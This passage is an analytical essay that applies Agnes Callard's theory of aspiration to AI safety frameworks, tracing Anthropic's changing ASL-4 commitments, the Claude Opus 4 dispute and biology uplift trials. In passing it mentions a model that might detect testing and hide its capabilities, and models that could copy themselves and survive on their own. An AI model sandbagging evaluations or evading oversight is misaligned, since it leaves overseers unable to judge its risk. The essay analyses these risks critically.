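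Callard concluded that people cannot aspire to something bad. She tried to write about an aspiring gangster, but each version could equally be read as the story of an ambitious one. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard’s “Aspiration”*, worries that this conclusion moralises the account of aspiration. She points to Motörhead, which set out to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world, and imagines the band practising hard towards that end. If Callard is right, a person might be entirely sincere and still not be aspiring, because her goal has no value.

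Aspirants need other people because they can't reliably judge their own progress. As Callard puts it, they keep trying until they get something right, "without knowing in advance what “right” is". Callard thinks teachers should provide an environment in which students are likely to find what they can't yet describe. A teacher who treats students as customers assumes they already know what they want from their education, and one who implants the correct preferences takes the work away from them. Her answer to Meno is that a person can start with an inkling, act on it, and rely on others to help correct it.

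### Whether a partial grasp is already an ordinary reason

Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, thinks the new kind of reason Callard proposes is unnecessary. Callard says that the music student partly grasps the value of music, but disregards that grasp when explaining the student's reasons. Suppose a piece of music once moved or baffled the student, or she has noticed that some people get far more out of music than she does. She can then say that she is taking the class to learn what others hear in music, which is an ordinary reason that she already has.

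Wolfson argues that the two faces of a proleptic reason are two separate reasons. Callard's student has one of them, the grade, but lacks the other, a full appreciation of music, so the second can't explain why she does her homework. Wolfson also doubts that many people resemble this student, who pinches herself to stay awake through music she doesn't enjoy. He suspects that such a person acts from guilt or vanity. Someone learning to like music would more plausibly remind herself what drew her to it.

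Katsafanas reaches a similar conclusion from his own experience of running. At first he hated it, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. As he kept going, running became easier, he noticed new things about it, and he came to love it. He had ordinary reasons at every stage, and only their balance changed. He accepts that Jane's two motives combine into something that neither would be alone, but points out that this is common. A good athlete wants to win and also wants opponents who might beat him, and we can understand him without a new theory of reasons. People also rarely understand their aims completely, even in familiar activities such as arguing with a friend.

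Callard's remarks to Marshall suggest a reply. Callard says that when Jane is dissatisfied that only grades motivate her, she is trying to acquire a desire, rather than having one more desire alongside the others. Callard compares this with an arrow in flight, whose motion cannot be reduced to even a complete list of the positions it occupies. A list of what Jane wants at each moment would similarly leave out that she is changing. Wolfson answers that dissatisfaction is an ordinary part of a person's present motivation, and that it is enough to distinguish Jane from a student who likes music just as much and is content with that.

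Wolfson's argument is more convincing. Jane can fully explain, in the present tense, why she enrolled. The only part of Callard's account that holds up is her description of how someone with such a reason behaves. Jane knows that her understanding is incomplete, and she is willing to give it up for a better one. A developer could do the same, whether philosophers call its reason proleptic or ordinary.

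Wolfson's version is also more demanding in one respect. On his account, a person's reason for pursuing a standard is their partial grasp of it, so someone with no grasp of it has no such reason. He describes someone who is tired of city life and dreams of starting a farm but knows nothing about farming, and he questions whether this person even wants to run a farm. A company that says it is committed to safety but can't name anything it would refuse to do is in much the same position. Before it can claim to be learning what acceptable safety is, it should be able to describe some clear cases of what is unacceptable.

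### What a developer is missing

Callard and these reviewers discuss individual people, so she may not endorse applying her account to an AI developer. Whether the account applies depends first on what the developer is missing, which could be a fact, a test, or an understanding of what acceptable safety is.

Suppose a developer plans a trial in which 100 novices attempt a difficult laboratory step without a model and another 100 attempt it with one (the numbers are again invented). Before the trial, the developer is missing a fact, because it doesn't know how many in each group will succeed. If nobody knows how to run such a trial safely, or the available trials give unreliable results, the developer is missing a test. In both cases ordinary means-end reasoning explains what it should do. It knows what it wants to find out and why, so it can pay researchers to find out or to design a better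 trial. Callard would call this ambition, however difficult the research was.

Suppose the trial is flawless, and 5 novices succeed without the model and 12 with it. Everyone at the company has the same figures, but they may still disagree about whether the model's help is "significant". If they do, the threshold fails the British government's test of agreement between observers, and another trial of the same kind is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

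Developers might only need to make a decision. A town can set a speed limit of 30 miles per hour without showing that 31 would be wrong, and a developer could choose a figure for its trial in the same way. But the town has a fairly good idea of what speed limits are for and what would make one unreasonable. A developer may be less sure. It has to judge how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it and won't share the profits, and whether the model's benefits to vaccine researchers help offset that risk. For more advanced systems, it also has to judge how much control people must keep over an AI that does much of its own research. A developer with only a rough idea of the answers does not yet understand the standard itself, and only then could it need a proleptic reason to pursue it.

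Wolfson gives a sceptic some grounds for saying that even this is not a new value. He doubts that new activities create many new values, since gymnasts on the pommel horse show the same grace and precision that people admire elsewhere. Preventing mass death is hardly a new value either, so a developer might only have to work out what its existing values require, as Callard did when she gave up vegetarianism. This seems right for biological weapons, where most of the open questions are factual. It is less convincing for control over AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them, because people disagree about what good oversight would be as well as how to achieve it.

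Aspiration therefore applies to only a small part of what the published frameworks lack. A developer doesn't need to learn a new value before it can set up a risk committee or publish its reasons for a revision. A developer that describes such omissions as part of a learning process is using the difficulty of one problem to excuse its inaction on others.

A developer can also misjudge which kind of gap it has. Anthropic found its thresholds more ambiguous than it had expected. It may have started out like Callard's ambitious person, who thinks he understands the goal and only has to reach it, and then found that it understood the goal less well than it thought. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the goal was clear enough but the tests were poor. To tell which explanation is right, the company would have to separate the ambiguous results that better measurement could resolve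 from those its own experts would disagree about even with perfect measurements.

Wolfson also disputes Callard's claim that a medical student who wants to help patients must, for the time being, aim mainly at learning what helping them involves. Wolfson replies that the student is aiming at helping patients, and that her education is a means to it. Similarly, a developer should aim to keep people from being harmed, and its own growth as an organisation matters only as far as it serves that aim. A framework is misdirected if it describes the company's progress in detail but barely describes the harms it is supposed to prevent.

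### Three signs of good faith

Outsiders can't directly see whether a company is trying to learn a standard or only wants the reputation for it. Thomason describes the same problem in people who take up yoga. Someone who goes to every class and works on her poses may not know whether she is starting to enjoy yoga or just telling herself so, and her friends may not know either. Telling the difference is even harder when there is social pressure to have the aspiration, as there is on AI companies to appear responsible. Thomason adds that looking back doesn't always resolve the question, because people sometimes acquire a new value without setting out to.

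Callard's account nevertheless suggests three things to look for, and outsiders can check each of them without knowing what anyone at the company feels.

One test is whether the developer admits specifically what its framework lacks. Callard's proleptic reasoner, who pursues a value she does not yet fully understand, knows that her grasp is incomplete. A developer shows the same awareness when it says which criterion is missing and what it can't yet judge as a result. Anthropic's admission that it cannot yet detail its evaluations does this, as does the explicitly empty hole that Hubinger proposed. A general statement that the science is young is much weaker evidence, because it commits the company to nothing and applies equally to every line of the document. But even a precise admission is easy to make, and Callard's reasoner also feels the need to improve. If a company repeats the same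 admission in version after version without showing any work on the problem, the admission begins to count against the company.

One test is whether a developer accepts correction from outside. People who aspire to a standard they don't yet understand cannot reliably tell whether they are doing well, so they submit to the judgement of others. The developers' record on this is poor. When researchers graded their frameworks, none of the twelve had promised to let outside evaluators work without restrictions. Accepting correction doesn't prove good faith, since, as Wolfson points out, a social climber learning to talk about wine also needs someone to correct him, even if he only wants to fake it. But a company that refuses correction while admitting that it doesn't understand the standard cannot explain well how it expects to learn it.

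It is unclear who could correct a company that is pursuing a safety standard it doesn't yet understand. Katsafanas notes that Callard's aspirants all have people to imitate who already have the value they aspire to. A music student has a teacher who loves music, but no company has shown how to make an AI far more capable than its overseers acceptably safe. Nuclear power and aviation are only partial models. Callard's reading of Socrates offers a way round this. She tells Cowen that Socrates divided the search for truth between two people, one who puts forward a claim and one who tries to refute it. Somebody devoted to finding truths tends to neglect avoiding errors, and vice versa. The person who refutes a claim doesn't need to know the right answer, so an outside reviewer who couldn't write a complete safety standard can still show that a proposed threshold would let through a model that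 everybody agrees is dangerous.

**Refusing a shortcut that meets only the letter of the standard** is the strongest of the three signs, and it is what distinguishes Jane from Brad. It is also the hardest to observe, because the two students behave alike until someone offers them the grade without the learning. Anthropic says it refused such a shortcut when it declined to define its higher safety levels in a way that made compliance easy. That counts in its favour, but it then restructured the policy and withdrew its promise to pause. Jane would look less admirable if she refused to cheat in the exam and then persuaded the school to abolish it. Whether that comparison is fair depends on whether the exam was testing the right thing, which requires a separate argument about the revision.

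An outside reviewer can identify a model that would satisfy a framework's wording while clearly violating its purpose, and then see whether the developer closes the gap or relies on it. This test doesn't depend on the company reporting its own temptation to exploit the wording. For instance, a framework might require tests before "deployment" but define the word to exclude use by the company's own staff. If the company had good reason to think internal use was just as dangerous, it could extend the tests to cover it. Refusing would not prove bad faith, since the change might be expensive or mistaken, but the company should then publicly explain its refusal by reference to the purpose of the tests.

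Alcibiades, a gifted politician in Plato's *Symposium*, shows how little the first sign is worth without the third. He says that Socrates is the only person who has ever made him feel ashamed of his life. He can't refute what Socrates tells him, but he returns to his old ways as soon as they part. He tries to trade sex for wisdom, and when Socrates proposes that they think things through together, he doesn't do it. Callard thinks he aspired but did not try hard enough, while Wolfson thinks he never really wanted to live as a philosopher. Someone deciding whether to rely on Alcibiades doesn't need to settle which of them is right.

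### Where a company differs from a student

Jane has both motives herself and feels the conflict between them, but in a company they may belong to different people. The safety staff may care about the framework's purpose and the sales staff about the customers it reassures, and nobody may be trying to move from one motive to the other. Employees also leave, so the people who eventually understand the standard may not be the ones who promised to find it. Katsafanas doubts that even a single medical student has one reason for everything she does over several years, and his doubt applies even more strongly to an organisation of thousands.

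A company can meet some version of two or three of the four conditions for valuing something. It can publish a belief that safety matters, give its staff rules that make safety a reason for acting, and set up a review of whether those rules are warranted, but it has no emotions of its own. Outsiders can sensibly ask how its decisions would change if profit conflicted with the purpose of the framework. The answer depends on who has the authority to delay a release, and whether those people keep that authority when a delay becomes expensive. A sincere chief executive is not enough, because the next one may not share the aspiration.

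The other, more serious difference is that a developer that misunderstands what acceptable safety is may harm people who had no part in its decision, whereas Jane loses only some time if she never learns to appreciate music. Callard's account explains why pursuing a value can be rational for the person pursuing it. It was not meant to settle whether someone may impose such a risk on others.

In his review of *Aspiration*, Robert Hartman worries that aspirants might turn out not to be responsible for who they become. They don't know quite what they are doing, and on a plausible view, people are responsible for the later results of their actions only if they could reasonably have foreseen them. A developer with an incomplete standard can foresee that it will make mistakes, even if it can't foresee which ones, so it can't excuse them by saying that nobody could have known where the threshold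 belonged. Similarly, a learner driver should not practise alone at high speed, because she can expect to misjudge a junction but doesn't know which one.

Callard's medical student is a better comparison than her music student, because patients bear some of the risk while the medical student learns. To limit that risk, she works under supervision, begins with tasks where mistakes do little harm, and takes examinations set by others; her sincere wish to become a good doctor isn't treated as a sufficient safeguard. Her partial grasp of what doctors do gives her good reason to study medicine, but it doesn't entitle her to operate. Likewise, a developer can have good reason to adopt an unfinished standard and work towards completing it without being entitled to build every model that the missing criteria would have covered. The student's school decides when she may go further, but most developers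 still make that decision themselves, so what they promise in writing before the standard is complete matters a great deal.

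## Writing the commitment to finish the standard

A developer that cannot yet write a criterion can still put in writing when it will do so, who will do it, and what happens if nobody does. Anthropic has made several such promises since 2023, with mixed results. A theory of how people plan and another of how lawmakers write law help separate the gaps a developer can reasonably leave from those it should close at once.

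### Plans with parts missing

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that most plans are partial. People settle on an end and leave many of the means for later, because they can't foresee the future in detail and have limited time to think. Suppose a woman decides in March to attend a wedding in Lisbon in June. She doesn't need to choose a hotel yet, but her plan already rules out agreeing to work in Toronto that weekend.

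She also has to fill in the plan in time. If the last seats are about to sell and she still does nothing to get one, she fails what Bratman calls means-end coherence. Her deadline is the last day she can get a seat, which may be weeks before the wedding. Likewise, a developer that intends to protect a future model against theft by a foreign state has to describe that protection early enough to build it before the model is ready.

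Bratman adds that plans are useful only if people don't reopen them whenever they become inconvenient. The woman may still cancel her trip for a good reason, and she wrongs nobody if she hasn't told anyone about it. A promise is different because the people who rely on it are entitled to have it kept. Anthropic described its policy in 2024 as both an internal operating procedure and a public commitment, and part of the later argument over ASL-4 comes from people reading it as only one of these.

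### When it pays to decide later

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the cost of fixing a law's content before people act with the cost of leaving it to a court afterwards. He called the first kind of law a rule and the second a standard, a narrower use of the word than the usual one. A law on chemical waste could list every banned substance, or it could forbid unsafe disposal and let judges decide what that covers. Writing the list means studying many chemicals that nobody may ever dump. Under the general ban, courts study only the chemicals that come up, but each case takes more work, and factory owners have to guess in advance what a court will decide.

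The comparison depends heavily on how often the question will arise. Let F be the extra cost of writing the content now, n the number of times someone will apply it, d the saving each time, and b the benefit of people knowing the content before they act. Writing it now is worthwhile if

F < n × d + b

With invented values of F = 50, d = 5 and b = 0, a lawmaker should write the rule if it will apply more than ten times. With the same F and d, a developer that expects to use a criterion on four models before it goes out of date should wait unless b is more than 30.

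For test questions, n is small because they become outdated quickly, and engineers can prepare without seeing the exact questions. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it stopped specifying its tests in its policy in 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. For safeguards, b can be large even if the developer applies them to a single model, because teams may need a year to build them. A sensible framework could therefore leave the test questions undecided for longer than the safeguards.

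Kaplow's comparison assumes that the judge and the factory owner are different people. A developer that completes its own criterion after seeing its model's results can choose a test the model passes. This is another reason to write tests early, but not necessarily years early. Scientists deal with a similar temptation by registering their analysis before collecting data, and a developer could publish its test plan before testing each model.

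### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic compared its first policy to "building the airplane while flying it". Biosafety levels cover germs that already exist, but the higher ASLs were for models nobody had built, and Anthropic expected that any definitions it wrote then would almost certainly not last. So it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and made what it called an iterative commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, ASL-5 by the time it reached ASL-4, and so on.

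The detailed wording was stricter than this summary. Anthropic would define the ASL-4 capabilities, and tests for early warning signs of them, before it first trained an ASL-3 model, by which it meant before continuing to train a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. In the post announcing the policy, Anthropic said it had also committed to write the ASL-4 safety measures before reaching ASL-3.

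Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 might involve AI models becoming the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, or a model being able to survive and copy itself in the real world until people made a focused effort to stop it. It warned that the final version would probably look little like these guesses. It also expected the tests to be hard to design, since a misaligned model at that level might notice that it was being tested and hide what it could do.

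This was a fairly strong promise to finish. If a model set off the ASL-3 tests before Anthropic had written the ASL-4 ones, Anthropic could not continue training, so missing the deadline would be expensive. The board had to approve every change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to both every quarter and point out any deficiencies, and Anthropic undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But Anthropic did not say how detailed a definition had to be, and the board could remove the deadline by the same procedure it would use to add a new test.

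### How the deadline moved

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 2.0. "ASL-3" now referred to a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. Anthropic called the ASL-4 thresholds "forthcoming" and gave no date for them. But it promised to assess any model that passed an ASL-3 threshold against the ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it, which moved the deadline for writing them from training to deployment. The changelog listed eleven changes, including the switch away from tests fixed in advance, but did not mention the 2023 deadline.

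Version 2.1 followed on 31 March 2025 and added the missing thresholds. The new weapons threshold, CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), covered substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic defined this as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic also split its threshold for automated AI research into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5.

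In the changelog, Anthropic said it had decided to drop its commitment to define the next level's evaluations by the time it developed models at the current level. It reasoned that thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels, so tying them to levels added unnecessary complexity. Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

This is a good reason to reword the promise, but not to drop the deadline. A model might be close to a dangerous threshold in biology and far from one in cyberattacks, so a single "ASL-4" covering both would be clumsy. But Anthropic could have promised, for each danger separately, to write the tests for the next threshold before training a model past the current one.

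Anthropic also committed to describing the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. It expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards, but wrote only, "We plan to add more information about what those entail in a future update." Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, kept that sentence. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

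| Document | What the developer still had to write | Last moment for writing it |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0, September 2023 | ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign tests | Before training continued past the ASL-3 warning signs |
| RSP 2.0, October 2024 | Thresholds for ASL-4 | Before deploying a model past an ASL-3 threshold |
| RSP 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | Safeguards for each higher threshold | Before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold |

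All three versions of the promise take the form "before doing X, we will write Y". X sets both the deadline and the penalty, because a developer that hasn't written Y can't do X. When Anthropic moved the deadline to a later step, it also postponed the point at which it would have to stop.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

The complaint appeared in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a newsletter article published just after the release. Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, but it now had a model under ASL-3 protections and no public definition of the ASL-4 standard. It still said it had ruled out the model's need for that standard. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

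Anthropic's staff also objected to the claim that ASL-4 was undefined. They pointed to the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 thresholds in the current policy, and said they had tested Opus 4 against both before release and described the tests in its system card, the report published with the model. One critic who had repeated the claim on a forum retracted it and apologised. Obsolete added the company's response to the article but kept its main objection, that the 2023 promise had covered warning-sign evaluations as well as thresholds, and the policy contained only the thresholds.

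The documents support parts of both accounts. Anthropic had defined an ASL-4 threshold for weapons and, by its own account, had tested the model against it, as it had promised in October 2024. But AI R&D-4 was a poor example of an ASL-4 threshold, despite the number in its name, because a model that reached it would need only ASL-3 security and a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. AI R&D-5 was the threshold that required ASL-4 security. For CBRN-4, nobody outside the company could read what the ASL-4 safeguards would be.

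Testing the model before release also differs from specifying the tests before training it. Under the 2023 wording, outsiders could have examined the ASL-4 tests before anyone knew how the model would score, whereas with a system card they see the tests and the scores together. This matters less if the tests are obviously demanding, but outsiders can only judge that once the product is on sale.

Anthropic did disclose that it had dropped the promise, so critics who said it gave no notice overstated their case. The change was in the changelog, and Obsolete corrected its article to say that a redline (a marked-up copy showing the changes) discussed it too. But few of the people relying on the promise were likely to look there. On Anthropic's main page of updates, the entry for 31 March 2025 mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the old one it replaced, so a reader of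 that page would have thought Anthropic had only added a commitment.

When Obsolete also posted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its promise. Anthropic had applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without determining that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and by March it had withdrawn the promise through its own procedure. However, the original deadline fell during training, and a model released in May may well have been in training before the end of March. The public documents don't show whether the deadline had already passed when Anthropic withdrew the promise.

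It is fairest to say that Anthropic kept its weaker 2024 promise and gave up its stronger 2023 one. As a plan, the first version was open to revision, and the company followed the rules for revising it. But people who had treated it as a promise had reason to expect the company to announce the change directly and explain why it had to drop the deadline as well as the wording. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in 2026 about later changes, similarly thought it showed more integrity to break a commitment officially than to break it silently later or to change the policy silently just before a release.

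### A deadline on the calendar

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. In it, they would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose the thresholds, and describe what they would do if a model crossed one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

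The deadline had an effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in early February 2025, just before or during the summit. But at most about twelve of the twenty eventual signatories could have met the deadline, since METR found only twelve frameworks even ten months later. Three of those lacked capability thresholds, the main thing the signatories had promised to write.

Outsiders can check whether a company has published a document by a given date, but they can't see when a model in training sets off a warning. However, a deadline also encourages companies to publish whatever is ready. xAI released a draft at the time of the summit and said it planned to issue a revised version within three months, but didn't do so until August. The commitments did not say what would happen to a company that published late, published a draft or published nothing, and the companies without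 frameworks could go on building models.

Anthropic's 2023 deadline had the opposite strengths. It was tied to the danger, so it would have come sooner if the models had improved faster, and missing it would have stopped training. But only Anthropic could tell when it was approaching. A careful developer can set both kinds of deadline and follow whichever comes first.

### What a promise to finish needs

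The trigger has to leave enough time for the work that follows. In its first policy, for example, Anthropic aimed to set its tests to trigger a sixfold increase in effective compute before the real danger. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase, so a model that just missed triggering the warning at one test could grow at most fourfold before the next. That would leave a further 1.5-fold increase before the danger.

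Anthropic later roughly estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about six months (ln 6 ÷ ln 35 ≈ 0.50 years). That may be long enough to write tests, but it is short for building defences against a foreign intelligence service. If a safeguard takes a year to build, the developer has to describe it well before the first warning. Because forecasts of AI progress are unreliable, the developer should also work backwards from the early end of the forecast, not from the middle.

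In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to specify the safeguards for its AI research threshold in more detail once a model reached an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching this checkpoint would not by itself require stronger safeguards, so staff had less reason to deny that a model had reached it. A trigger should also cover a model that the developer treats as dangerous without having confirmed that it is. Otherwise a company could apply ASL-3 protections as a precaution and claim that the deadline for defining ASL-4 had not arrived.

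A specific person has to write the missing standard, and someone else has to decide whether it is good enough. In the CBRN-4 sentence, "we" plan to add information, so no individual is responsible if it never appears. Anthropic handled a smaller gap better in the same policy. Where the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, and would aim to clarify it in the next version. Readers therefore know who decides for now and roughly when to expect a correction. For an entire missing standard, though, the chief executive is a poor final judge, because the same person wants to release the model.

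While a criterion is missing, the developer needs a temporary one. Anthropic set one in 2023 for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. It later said it had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. In 2024 it concluded that the level was too low to justify ASL-3 safeguards and turned it into a checkpoint. It is better for a temporary criterion to be too strict than too lax, because excess strictness costs the developer some money and delays its work, while laxness leaves other people exposed. For cyberattacks, by contrast, versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had only an "ongoing assessment". Anthropic would consult experts, run tests and consider restricting access, but no result obliged it to act until it had written a threshold.

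Replacing a placeholder can cause trouble. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests with ones it considered better, although on one reading of its policy it should have updated the policy first. A framework should therefore state who may replace a temporary criterion and whether the replacement may be weaker.

Deadlines tend to slip when missing them has no consequence. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit. It then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that frequent deadlines had pushed teams into rushed testing. The delay did no obvious harm and the explanation is plausible, but the example shows how easily a company that judges itself can change the deadline instead of the work.

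The consequence should follow automatically, and it should be one the company would accept. A rule that halted all training and withdrew every product would be so severe that the board would probably amend it before it took effect. A rule that forbids only the next, larger model is easier to keep. It still gives the company a strong reason to finish the standard, because the team that wants to train the larger model needs it as much as the safety team does.

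Finally, the developer has to publish the result and report its failures in the same place as its promises. Some details must stay private. Anthropic, for example, keeps its list of dangerous weapons capabilities confidential and said it planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. A developer can still disclose that such a list exists, who approved it, and who outside the company has read it. Anthropic now does some of this for its other safety work. It reported on its policy updates page in April 2026 that it had met two goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list of safety aims introduced with version 3.0, and had replaced one of them with more detailed goals.

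### One clause, rewritten

The sentence about CBRN-4 itself had none of these features. The general rule elsewhere in the policy did set a deadline, but Anthropic could have met it by describing the ASL-4 safeguards the day before training a model that needed them. The following version illustrates what Anthropic could have written in May 2025, though the numbers are open to argument.

> The Responsible Scaling Officer will write the ASL-4 safeguards for CBRN-4 and the tests that would show a model approaching that threshold. The Board of Directors will decide whether they are adequate, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Board must approve them within 90 days of the day Anthropic first applies ASL-3 protections to any model, even as a precaution, and in any case by 31 December 2025. Until the Board approves them, Anthropic will test every new model for CBRN-4 capabilities before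 deploying it, and will not deploy a model unless it can rule out that the model has reached the threshold. If the Board misses the deadline, Anthropic will not train any model with more effective compute than its largest existing one until the Board approves them. Anthropic will publish the approved safeguards and tests within 14 days of approval, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. It will announce a missed deadline on its main policy page within 14 days, and any change to this clause at least 30 days before the change takes effect.

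Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, so the 90 days would have ended on 20 August. Under the rewritten clause, Anthropic would have had to finish the ASL-4 safeguards by then, give up training larger models, or announce a month in advance that it was changing the clause. The higher safety levels were still largely undefined about six months later, when version 3.0 replaced the old policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 between those dates.

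Anthropic might well have chosen to change it. It could have argued that nobody knew how to write adequate ASL-4 safeguards in 90 days, and that halting would have given the lead to less careful companies. The clause can't prevent such a change, but the company would have had to argue for it in public before it took effect, while employees, customers and governments could still respond. The clause also doesn't guarantee a good standard. A board under pressure could approve a vague three-page document just before the deadline, so the published text would need to be specific enough for outsiders to criticise.

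The fixed date at the end of 2025 guards against a less visible way to avoid the commitment. The 90 days begin only when Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections, so without that date, a company that wanted more time could decide that its ambiguous test results did not call for those protections.

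## Deciding when the evidence cannot show whether a threshold is crossed

By 2025, the leading models were close to the biology thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to treat models whose test results were ambiguous.

### Why biology tests stopped sorting models

Some tests are saturated, meaning that they have become too easy to separate the models a developer should worry about from the rest. One such test has 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. When OpenAI gave it to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks, in July 2025, every model in the comparison, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. But on questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. On a third test, about know-how that scientists usually pick up through experience,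 every model beat four in five of the experts with doctorates, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. Someone could use these results to argue either that the models were better than experts or that they were worse.

Even a test that sorts models well is only a proxy for the harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial at the six other companies it examined.

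According to *Primers • Claude 4*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, the group without Claude scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The second score is about 2.53 times the first. Anthropic had set its limit for acceptable risk at 2.8 times and judged the result too close to rule out the danger. If the group without Claude had scored 20%, well within the margin of error, the ratio would have been 3.15, which is over the limit. The scores were also for written plans, and people who can write a plan might still fail at the first step in a laboratory.

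Developers have since built more realistic proxies. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. But such a test doesn't require keeping real cells alive, which is where a novice might well get stuck.

### A trial with real laboratory work

The best public evidence on novices comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI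 models.

The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that makes cells glow green. The staff gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

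Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, the share of people who completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible both with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling them.

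The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They estimate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures favoured the group with AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range for that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean AI had no effect.

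Neither people who think the danger is exaggerated nor people who think it has arrived can rely on the trial. It could easily have missed a large effect, so it can't rule out that AI helps novices. The estimate suggesting that AI does help comes from an analysis that the researchers chose after seeing how few people had finished.

The trial is even weaker evidence about newer models. The models it tested often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer such errors, and they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. In other ways, the trial would understate how hard an attack is, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simplified. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, nearly six months after the last session, OpenAI had released a model that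 it was treating as dangerous in both biology and cyberattacks.

### Acting as though the model is past the threshold

A developer that cannot wait for better evidence can make a precautionary designation, which means treating a model as past a threshold because the developer cannot rule out that it is. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff had to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, using strong test results and evidence that a realistic attacker couldn't get more capability out of the model than the tests did. If they couldn't, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

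In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks. Some outside testers also reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, told TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the risk in question was a model helping a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon.

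After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model, Opus 4, whether or not the tests required them, so that it could practise using them before they were essential. It said that it might remove them if further study showed that the model did not need them. But when it released Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic still wrote that it would "treat" the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, and it kept the ASL-3 protections.

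Anthropic said in September 2026 that Opus 4 had not been capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. This doesn't by itself show that the 2025 decision was a false alarm, because the threshold was about novices, who may benefit from advice that an expert doesn't need.

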